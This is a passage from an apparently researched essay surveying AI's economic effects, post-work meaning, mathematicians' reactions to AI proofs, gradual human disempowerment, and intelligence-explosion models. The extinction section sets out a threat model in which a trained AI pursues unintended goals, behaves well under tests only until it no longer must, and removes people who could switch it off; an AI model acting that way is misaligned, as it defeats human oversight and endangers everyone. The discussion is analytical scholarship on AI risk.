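Robots of this kind would remove a very large obstacle to growth by ending the shortage of human workers. They could staff laboratories all night and build the hospitals for Amodei's trials, which would greatly strengthen the case for fast growth. But wheat would still take months to ripen, and people living beside a proposed quarry could still object to it. The robots would also have to become reliable first, which can be slow. Jones points out that self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005 and have needed more than twenty years of development since then.

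### The evidence from software

Programming is the best place to test these views in 2026, because AI is more advanced there than in almost any other work and customers can download software in seconds.

Large companies have adopted AI for writing code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from just over a quarter in late 2024. At the payments company Stripe, AI agents produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week that contain no human-written code.

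Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of this activity reached users. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that do a whole task alone.

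| What developers produced | Amount after adopting the tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote seventeen times as much code but released only 30% more software. People still had to review the changes, test the product and decide whether to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that followed, which means that more of one could do little to replace the other. They also found that new apps had become more common overall across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users hadn't found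 the good ones yet.

The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and Quartz (2026) notes that code written now may not ship for months. Eastwood adds in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software themselves. The true effect on releases may therefore be larger than 30%, but it would have to be far larger to match the growth in code.

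Smaller studies show what takes up the time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output. They took about nine months with the AI tool to double their number of pull requests, and the researchers couldn't tell how much the added code was worth. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a physicist who supervised an AI agent writing scientific software. The program passed its numerical tests, but he noticed a physically invalid calculation.

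People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The developers used AI tools from early 2025. METR later found signs that newer tools did speed developers up, but called that evidence very weak.

The evidence on jobs is mixed, as the slow-task calculation would predict. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes there are now more of them, on higher pay, because they do much more than read scans. If AI takes over 75% of a job, the person who does the rest can become more valuable, but pay falls if AI takes over the whole job, as it could for taxi drivers. The e-commerce company Shopify already requires teams to show why AI can't do a job before they ask to hire someone. At the company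 that doubled its pull requests, developers worked about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

So far the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Even in software, the field most favourable to AI, an enormous gain in one task has led to only a modest gain in finished products and no measurable increase in their use. World output has not accelerated either.

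But we would also expect these figures early in a much faster change, because the slow tasks limit the overall pace until AI can do them too. There is a hint of movement, as tools that complete lines of code raised releases by 10% and agents that work alongside the developer raised them by a further 20%. If AI takes over reviewing and testing, releases should begin to catch up with the amount of code written. If they don't, despite much better models, the case for decades of gradual adoption becomes far stronger.

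### What would feel the same

Altman thinks even a fast change may not feel fast. He writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that the take-off has already started, and that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He expects other things to be wildly different, with intelligence and energy becoming abundant. But he observes that people get used to marvels quickly. They were amazed when AI could write a beautiful paragraph and soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel.

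The head of an AI company has an interest in a reassuring forecast. Still, everything on his list depends on human nature, which neither faster growth nor cheaper software would change by itself.

He is also right that living through a change differs from arriving after it. If Gordon's century of change in America, from 1870 to 1970, were squeezed into ten years, a girl who was ten at the start would see it all by twenty. She would meet the new inventions one at a time, with neighbours who were learning about them too, so she wouldn't be lost like Urban's man from 1750. But she might train as a seamstress, then as a telegraph operator, and see both jobs disappear before she became good at either.

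## 2024 to 2026: human purpose and control among more capable machines

The seamstress who became a telegraph operator could still look for a third job, but she would have none to find if machines did everything better than people, even if everybody had plenty of money. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what would be left for anybody to do.

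### No work, and then no need for effort

In a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work. People still have reasons to make an effort, because anyone who wants to be fit has to run, and anyone who wants to read Russian has to learn it. Bostrom thinks a society could cope with this by teaching people to use their leisure well, through art, sport, conversation and good food.

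In "deep redundancy", those other reasons disappear too. Tiny robots could condition a person's muscles during sleep, and a machine could write knowledge of Russian directly into the brain. People could still run and study, but neither would be the best way to get fit or learn a language. Bostrom calls this "post-instrumental", because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. People could also reshape their own minds, for example to switch off boredom.

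He thinks five kinds of value could survive:

- pleasure, which could be far greater than anything people feel now
- rich experience, such as appreciating great art or a scientific theory that somebody else discovered
- activity for its own sake, like walking a dog or playing cricket
- artificial purpose, which comes from goals that people adopt in order to have something to strive for
- ties to other people and to traditions, which can give someone a task that no machine could do for them

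In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander gives examples of tasks that a machine can't do for a person. A robot can't fast for you on Yom Kippur, and if your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only you and your relatives can do that.

These ties seem the most promising item on the list. A child who wants her father to read to her wants him, even if someone else could read better. But that holds only while she cares who is reading, and she might come to prefer a machine that never gets tired and knows every story.

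Alexander finds some of the artificial purposes gimmicky. In one, a person pledges to be sad unless somebody else climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a real difference to someone. He also doubts that sport would stay interesting. If a computer could work out from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years, there would be little reason to watch. He prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the machines don't rescue people, and a climber who falls into a crevasse dies. These zones would bring back danger, but only for people who chose to enter them.

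The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that people must produce something of value to have a meaningful life, which they could hardly do in a deep utopia. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton points out that Bostrom never says how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning, so we can't tell from the book whether the gain would outweigh the loss.

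### A life of games

The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher had already worked on the same problem in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hurry to get rid of it. He worries much more about automating the rest of life, which could take away people's achievements and make them passive recipients of whatever machines provide.

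Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter (2023) write in *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life* that Danaher thinks a meaningful life must fulfil the person living it and make some positive difference to the world. If machines make the scientific discoveries and work out how to distribute food, people can make much less of a difference.

People could try to keep up by merging with machines, which brings back the earlier arguments about enhancement. *What are we going to do?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2019) explains that Danaher rejects this option because it would make people too dependent on technology and still leave them working. He would rather leave the important tasks to machines and have people devote their lives to games, crafts and invented worlds.

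The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to use clubs. In Suits's utopia, where there are no necessary obstacles, people could still invent unnecessary ones. In Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher discusses an objection by Christopher Yorke. Yorke doubts that anybody could design games good enough to prevent boredom there, and more generally that we can make sense of a world where nobody needs to do anything. If he is right, we can't judge whether Suits's utopia would be worth having.

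Ober and Tasioulas object more directly in *Work, Play, Reality*. They define achievement as meeting a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end. A nurse who gets a frightened child safely through an operation has achieved something, whereas a golfer's end is only to put a ball in a hole. They also suspect that factory workers who play football in their lunch break play mostly for fun. They conclude that for most people, skill at games can't replace what a nurse, plumber or farmer gets from work.

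This is a serious problem for Danaher, because he agrees that a meaningful life should make a positive difference to the world. But it doesn't help Ober and Tasioulas in a post-instrumental world, where the child would be safer with a machine. A nurse who insisted on doing the job would put the child at risk for her own sense of achievement.

Cea and colleagues suggest *buen vivir* ("good living") instead, an idea from Latin American indigenous cultures that centres on community and nature. They argue that living in virtual worlds would make friendships depend on technology and cut people off from the living world. They may well be right about virtual worlds, but if machines can grow better food, people won't need to grow food with their neighbours any more than they need to play golf.

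### A village without work

Nobody has lived in a post-instrumental world, but many people have lost their work. The textile factory in Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna, closed in 1929 and 1930, and most families lost their wages. Soon afterwards, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village's nearly 1,500 inhabitants.

Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the villagers had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging. The men drifted along the main street, stopped again and again, and could hardly say what they had done all day. The women kept more of a routine, because they still had to cook, clean and look after children. Jahoda later argued that, besides money, a job gives people a timetable, company outside the family, a shared purpose, a place in society and a reason to get up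 and do something.

The villagers were also so poor that when a dog disappeared, its owner assumed somebody had eaten it. The study therefore can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing an income, and it provides little evidence about a rich society without jobs.

A later experiment separated the effects of work and income. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and gave others the same amount of money without work. Work improved their psychological well-being much more than money alone did, and about two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. But there was very little else to do in the camps, so the experiment can't show that people with good schools, friends and hobbies would miss having a job.

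Research on retirement is more encouraging. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed unemployed Germans as they reached retirement. Their days stayed much the same, but they became noticeably more satisfied with their lives. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied afterwards as before. This is probably because society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. If nobody had to work, people might not feel ashamed of being out of work.

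But most pensioners remember decades when other people needed them, and many still help raise their grandchildren, so we can't infer from the research how someone who had never been needed, and never expected to be, would feel.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat any human. People still play chess, and the website Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025.

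People also got better at Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it improved markedly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and players tried more new moves. But Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity he could not defeat.

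Most players evidently don't share his view. They want to know whether one person can beat another, just as people watch sprinters who are slower than a cyclist. This supports Bostrom and Danaher, since people can care deeply about a contest that software on any phone would win.

But chess shows only that a game can stay popular after machines surpass people at it, not that people could build their whole lives on games. Nobody needed a chess game the way a patient needs an operation, so nothing practical was lost when machines became the stronger players. Most players also have jobs and families that give their lives meaning.

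### The mathematicians in October 2026

Mathematics is a better test because mathematicians enjoy the search but also want the answer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by one of its AI models. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) counts more than 372 proofs or partial proofs of open problems, about 300 of them formally verified, and says each took about three hours of computing.

Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that some papers later needed correction or withdrawal. But she also quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who said one proof would have instantly won a human the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

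Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, cried so hard that he woke his daughter after the model had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on a conjecture with his group, compared their experience to an archaeological dig that was slowly exposing a dinosaur until a company blew up the site, gave them the bones and left. Tasmin Chu, who was early in her career, said she grieved less for the answer to her problem than for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on it.

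Chu's loss helps to explain why mathematicians were affected more than chess players. People can still play new games of chess after a computer has played one, but a theorem can be proved for the first time only once. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said that nobody can unhear a spoiler. Mathematicians could avoid reading a computer's proofs and look for their own, but they would then be playing a game in Suits's sense.

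Others had already found ways to enjoy working with AI. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Abhishek Saha, a mathematician in London, felt like a conductor who no longer had to be the whole orchestra. But in the same article Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, describes spending a long time on two problems that a model then solved at its first attempt, which he found strange and "not particularly pleasant".

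Many mathematicians answer that proofs were never the main point. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. Twenty-five leading mathematicians took a similar view in an open letter, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. Three days after the October release, Tao told a Caltech audience that pursuing solutions alone was now harming mathematics, as reported in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

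Zaremsky and Chu are right that a machine can't understand a theorem for somebody else. A proof that no person has read adds nothing to what people understand. But if mathematicians only study what machines have found, they are appreciating mathematics rather than discovering it. That fits Bostrom's idea of rich experience, though it isn't the life Zaremsky and Chu had chosen.

The reactions can't show how most mathematicians feel, or how they will feel in five years. Those who had lost the most were probably more likely to write about it, and many wrote within days. They were also angry that OpenAI had given no warning, and some had urgent practical worries. Tristan Humbert, who was applying for research posts, spent the morning rewriting a plan that had become obsolete. Chu's loss would remain even in Bostrom's utopia, where worries about jobs would disappear.

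### What experts expected by 2035

Mathematicians are a small and unusual group. In early 2025, Elon University in North Carolina asked a wider range of technology experts how AI would change people over the next decade. The multiple-choice questions drew 301 responses, and nearly 200 experts wrote essays, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) and its accompanying *Graphic* (2025).

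About 61% of survey respondents expected "deep and meaningful" or "fundamental and revolutionary" change in people's abilities and behaviour. Half expected changes for the better and for the worse in fairly equal measure, while 23% expected them to be mostly for the worse and 16% mostly for the better.

The experts also considered twelve human traits and expected mainly negative change in nine of them, including the willingness to think deeply and confidence in one's own abilities. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

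The university didn't choose these 301 people at random, and experts who expect dramatic change may be more likely to respond. When it ran a similar exercise a year later, it invited more than 4,000 experts and only 386 answered any part of it, The Center Square reports. The 61% figure may therefore not hold for technology experts in general.

The public gave a similar answer to the experts, in a better sample. The polling company SSRS surveyed 1,005 American adults from a probability-based panel in July 2025. According to *Public views on being human in 2035* (2025), 52% expected revolutionary or deep change, 38% expected clear and distinct change, and 10% expected less. Neither the experts nor the public have a record of forecasting such changes correctly.

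Bostrom's utopia depends on people staying in charge. In his Overcoming Bias review of the book, Hanson thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world for long. A reader asked what humans would contribute to that world, arguing that creatures that contribute nothing to an ecosystem are treated as parasites.

### Losing control without a takeover

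Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if AI improved steadily and no machine ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
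3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that has replaced its workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that help it replace more.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

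The argument depends most on the influence people have without trying. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate children and keep their parents reasonably content. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. It could also use AI to replace its police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

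People could lose control even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A company that insists on human managers for every decision may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human generals may fear one that has replaced them with AI. The obvious remedies can also weaken people's position. If the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, people can afford to live, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them.

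Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may get richer, but they have less and less say. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, machines can use land and energy so profitably that people can no longer afford necessities.

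Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in this story pushes in the same direction, and that people in it slide towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how they have usually behaved. He expects movements, countermovements and political conflict to change the course of events. He thinks the largest upheaval might even come before the machines do, as people react to the prospect of them, and he calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

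Mathematicians have already shown some of this resistance. In *Mathematicians need to act*, the blogger tasmin urged colleagues to stop working with AI companies after a model solved a famous problem. Jedlička is surely right that people would notice and object. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist will lose to competitors who don't. A boycott by some mathematicians doesn't stop a company from producing proofs. To work, resistance would have to bind competitors too, as a law or treaty can.

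Another reply is that if AI systems faithfully served their users, people could ask them where society was heading and how to change course. That would help a great deal, but a faithful adviser might have to tell a factory owner that her business will fail unless she replaces her staff. Everyone could get excellent advice and still end up in a society nobody wanted, unless the advisers also helped people make and keep agreements.

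People might also keep control by owning the machines. Pensioners don't work, yet they own houses and shares, and politicians compete for their votes. But the judges and police officers who protect pensioners' property expect to grow old themselves, and machines in those jobs would not have that reason to protect people who had stopped contributing.

The early steps have good historical support, because governments and employers often treat people better when they need them. The later steps are much more speculative. No society has tried having people keep their votes and property but do no necessary work, so nobody knows how far their influence would fall.

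### The argument for extinction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expect something much worse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't design an AI's mind. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they don't understand how the numbers produce its behaviour.
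2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals persistently.
3. Those goals will differ from the ones its developers intended.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and without people who might switch the system off or build a rival.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, probably by means that nobody had foreseen.
6. People would get no second attempt, because nobody would survive the first failure.

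To support the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped people pass on their genes, including a desire for sweet food and sex. People then invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy those desires without helping to pass on genes.

In a review of the book, MacAskill replied that developers have far more control than evolution had. They can choose what a system learns from, test it in a vast range of situations and retrain it when it behaves badly. He also objected that an AI with slightly wrong goals wouldn't necessarily want everybody dead.

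Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that all the tests take place while people can still stop the machine, and that it might behave well only until it no longer has to. Our ancestors' taste for sugar also seemed to serve its purpose until people invented sweeteners. This is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show that training will fail.

Critics also point out that if AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems and use those systems to help control stronger ones. How much this helps depends on how abrupt take-off is. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even gradual progress must produce a first system able to defeat humanity, and that lessons from systems too weak to do so may not apply to it.

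A third disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would be kind to people. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the sun's light, so a superintelligence with even a slight concern for people could leave them the planet and give up almost nothing. Yudkowsky answered this argument in 2024 by pointing out that a man with $170 billion won't give you $77 just because it is the same fraction of his fortune. But he might if he cared about you a little, so the question is whether training would leave a machine with any such concern. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives some reason to hope so, but they could learn to copy how people talk about kindness without becoming kind.

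The first step accurately describes how companies build AI, and the fourth is plausible for any machine that doesn't care about people. The inference from "developers can't be sure of a system's goals" to "the goals will be fatally wrong" is much weaker. The argument gives good reason to treat extinction as a serious possibility, which would justify great caution even at a probability of 5%, but it doesn't justify the certainty in the book's title.

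### Comfortable and no longer in charge

Extinction would end everything people care about. It's harder to see why humanity's loss of standing should matter much if everyone survived in comfort, with their illnesses cured and their families around them.

One reason is that people use their standing to deal with every other change. When factories filled rivers with waste, people passed laws and built sewers. When leaded petrol turned out to harm children, governments banned it. If a new technology altered daily life, ageing or even human nature in ways that people hated, they could still try to undo it. Without their standing, they would keep their comforts only as long as the machines kept providing them, much as gorillas in a well-run reserve depend on its keepers.

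If people gave up their power to get rid of cancer, they would have no way to regain it once nobody needed them and they couldn't threaten anybody. Giving it up might still seem worthwhile, because most people have never had much power. A medieval serf decided almost nothing outside his own household, and a modern voter casts one vote among millions. But the serf's lord needed him to bring in the harvest and could be afraid of a revolt. Over the centuries, the descendants of serfs won rights and votes, partly because their rulers couldn't do without them.

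A wise and kind machine might still govern better than people do, and people might live happily under it, as children do under their parents. But children grow up and take over, and parents eventually have to answer for their mistakes. People who gave up control permanently would have to judge the machine correctly the first time, including what it would become after redesigning itself many times.

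None of this would have to be visible in daily life. A visitor from 2026 might enjoy the food, the company and the excellent hospitals for months before learning that people had no way to change the law.

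## 2025 to 2026: when AI research would speed itself up

The time people would have to protect their position depends largely on how quickly AI systems could improve one another. The fastest route is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an ever faster pace on existing chips, without waiting for new factories to make more.

Good had implicitly assumed that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson replaced that assumption with a number researchers could try to measure.

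### The returns to research

The number *r* is how many times AI software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI systems, or when the systems improve in some other equally valuable way.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and nobody adds any chips. Each time software doubles, there are twice as many artificial researchers. But each doubling also takes more work than the last, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If *r* is 2, a doubling takes 2^(1/2), or 1.41, times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. For any *r*:

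time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first one takes 12.

| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All later doublings included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 41 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 110 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | no limit |
| 0.7 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 29 | 39 | no limit |

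When *r* is 2, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 41 months, so growth is hyperbolic. When *r* is 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential. When *r* is 0.7, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the last.

Progress can still be fast while it is slowing down. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month instead of twelve, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with a year of improvement in the leading AI systems of 2025, which also benefited from more chips every year.

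### What past research suggests about *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast total research has grown. If total research doubled five times while software efficiency doubled seven times, *r* was 1.4. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the same figure for image recognition between 2012 and 2022. It measured research by the number of researchers, and efficiency by how little computing power a system needed to learn to recognise images equally well.

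Forethought collected Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the figure for language models comes from Ho and Whitfill.

| Type of software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
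| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The range is 0.8 to 2.4 for image recognition and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. The number of researchers is also a crude measure, because it doesn't show whether the average researcher got better or worse.

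These estimates already allow for ideas getting harder to find. An *r* of 1.4 means that each doubling takes about 64% more work than the last. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented the same difficulty across many industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the source of Thorstad's figures on chip research. Those figures imply an *r* of about 5 for chips, but *r* is below 1 for the economy as a whole, because output per person has grown more slowly than research. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the question for AI software is how much harder they get.

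None of the measurements quite fits the calculation, because researchers had more and more chips throughout the period, and most of the estimates cover the computing power needed to train a system rather than everything that makes it useful. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started from the image recognition figure and adjusted it step by step.

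| What the estimate takes into account | *r* after this step |
|---|---|
| Image recognition became cheaper to train | 1.4 |
| Better training methods also make systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Systems improve after training too, for example when developers give them better tools | 4 |
| Without new chips, researchers can't keep increasing the number of experiments | 3 |
| Without larger machines, researchers can't make the easy discoveries that need them | 1.7 |
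| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The data mostly support the first line, but the rest depends heavily on judgement. For instance, the step from 2.8 to 4 is a guess about how much developers can gain after training. Without it, the same reductions would leave *r* at about 0.8, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden therefore used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that *r* is above 1.

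### How large the jump would be

The table of doublings shows whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it would be at the start. To estimate that, Davidson and Houlden imagined an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much thinking to put into research.

In Davidson and Houlden's simple model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times faster, and having them think 30 times as fast makes it another 5.5 times faster, or about 15 times in all. The total is well below 900 (30 times 30) because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and because experiments need computing power as well as thought. Five AI researchers gave estimates that implied a speed-up of about ten times. Davidson and Houlden settled on a more cautious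 median of 8, within a range from 2 to 32.

They also expected the pace to change more gradually than in the table of doublings. If *p* is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles, then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

The simpler formula assumes that *p* is 1, so twice as many researchers do twice as much. Davidson and Houlden considered a value of about 0.3 more realistic. With *p* at 0.3, if *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.8 and 9.7 months, and the whole series of doublings takes about ten years instead of 41 months. Progress still speeds up only if *r* is above 1, but it takes much longer to become extreme.

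They ran many simulations with different values for each of these numbers and got these probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least ten years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of AI progress here means the recent yearly advance from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software had produced half of that advance, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years of software progress at the recent pace.

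A software intelligence explosion requires *r* to be above 1, because progress has to keep speeding up. But one year could bring several years of progress even if it didn't keep speeding up. If software progress became eight times faster and stayed there, one year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress. Much of the jump would come from the sudden arrival of so many researchers. The value of *r* matters more for how long the burst lasts and whether it brings ten or more years of progress.

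About three years of progress took AI from GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden also describe what six years of progress might do, using estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems as good as top human experts, thinking 30 times as fast, could end up with 30 million that were far better than any expert and thought 120 times as fast.

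They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't trust its exact numbers much. One problem is that AI able to do most of the research would arrive before AI able to do all of it, and would find many of the easy improvements first. When they included this gradual build-up, three years of progress within one year still looked likely and ten years of progress still looked unlikely. The probabilities assume that a company automates its research completely and doesn't pause to check that the systems are safe, so they aren't forecasts.

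### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training systems, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company gains a million artificial researchers but no additional chips, each can run very few experiments. How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading AI companies to estimate whether thinking could replace computing power in AI research, and their answer depended on which model they used. In one model, thinking could replace computing power quite easily. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of the leading AI systems, a company needed both. If the second result is right, a shortage of chips would soon limit what extra researchers could do. Because the same data fit two opposite conclusions, this question remains one of the weakest points in any forecast of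 a software intelligence explosion.

Forethought suggests several ways to do more research with the same chips. AI systems could check each experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Better software would let each experiment use less computing power. Companies could also run small experiments and use the results to predict what would happen at full size. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

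The GPT-4 example is encouraging, but it involved predicting how a known method would perform with more computing power. It is much less clear that small experiments would reveal a new method that works only in large systems. Allowing for a fixed supply of chips, Forethought lowered its best guess for *r* to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both a rapid slowdown and a strong acceleration.

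### Training the next system

Companies usually need months to train a leading system from scratch. If software were doubling every two weeks, the systems doing the research would be far out of date by the time their replacements were ready.

A company could deal with this by using some of its gains to shorten training. If better methods made training 30 times more efficient, it could train a system with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their model, they estimated that software would have to double about six times, rather than five, before the pace of progress doubled. None of their probabilities changed by more than two percentage points.

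The small effect is convincing for the first few years' worth of progress. For a longer explosion, it depends on shortening training repeatedly, and calculating a cut from two months to two minutes doesn't mean a company could achieve it.

### How far software could improve

Software improvements must eventually reach a limit, since no software could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate that limit by comparing AI with people. They estimated that a brain performs about 10^24 basic operations in thirty years of learning, and assumed that the first AI able to do all AI research would need 10^28 to train. Training could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient before it was as efficient as human learning.

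Software could probably learn more efficiently than a brain. Students spend only part of the day on useful study, often with mediocre teachers, and nerves carry signals slowly. AI systems could also share what they had learned directly instead of explaining it in words. Davidson and Houlden combined guesses for such advantages and concluded that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion (10^16). At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, that would be 6 to 16 years of progress.

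The range is enormous, and the upper end is very speculative. Even a distant limit can end the acceleration early, because in their model *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2 and there are 11 years of progress to go, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of that progress, when software has become roughly 70 times more efficient. Progress would still be fast then, but it would have begun to slow down.

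### Why the loop can't become instant

In the models so far, improvement is continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any research. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this delay rules out some of the most extreme forecasts.

In the 41-month series, software approaches infinity by a certain date, so the loop has to repeat an unlimited number of times before then. That is possible only if the time each repetition takes shrinks towards zero. If every repetition takes at least some minimum time, even a second, only a finite number fit into 41 months. Each one adds a finite improvement, so the total is finite too, however large the improvements are.

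Ord thinks the time each improvement takes is very unlikely to shrink to nothing. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools it works with in seconds, but that alone wouldn't improve it much. Better training methods take months to develop and test, and a new technology for making chips can take decades.

Software could still improve very quickly. Suppose *r* is 2, each repetition makes software twice as good, and no repetition can take less than a month. The first eight doublings take about 38 months. After that, software doubles every month, so it becomes about 4,000 times better within another year.

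Ord expects an explosion to go through something like these stages:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, each repetition gets shorter, and growth speeds up.
3. The repetitions can't get any shorter, and AI improves exponentially at a machine's pace.
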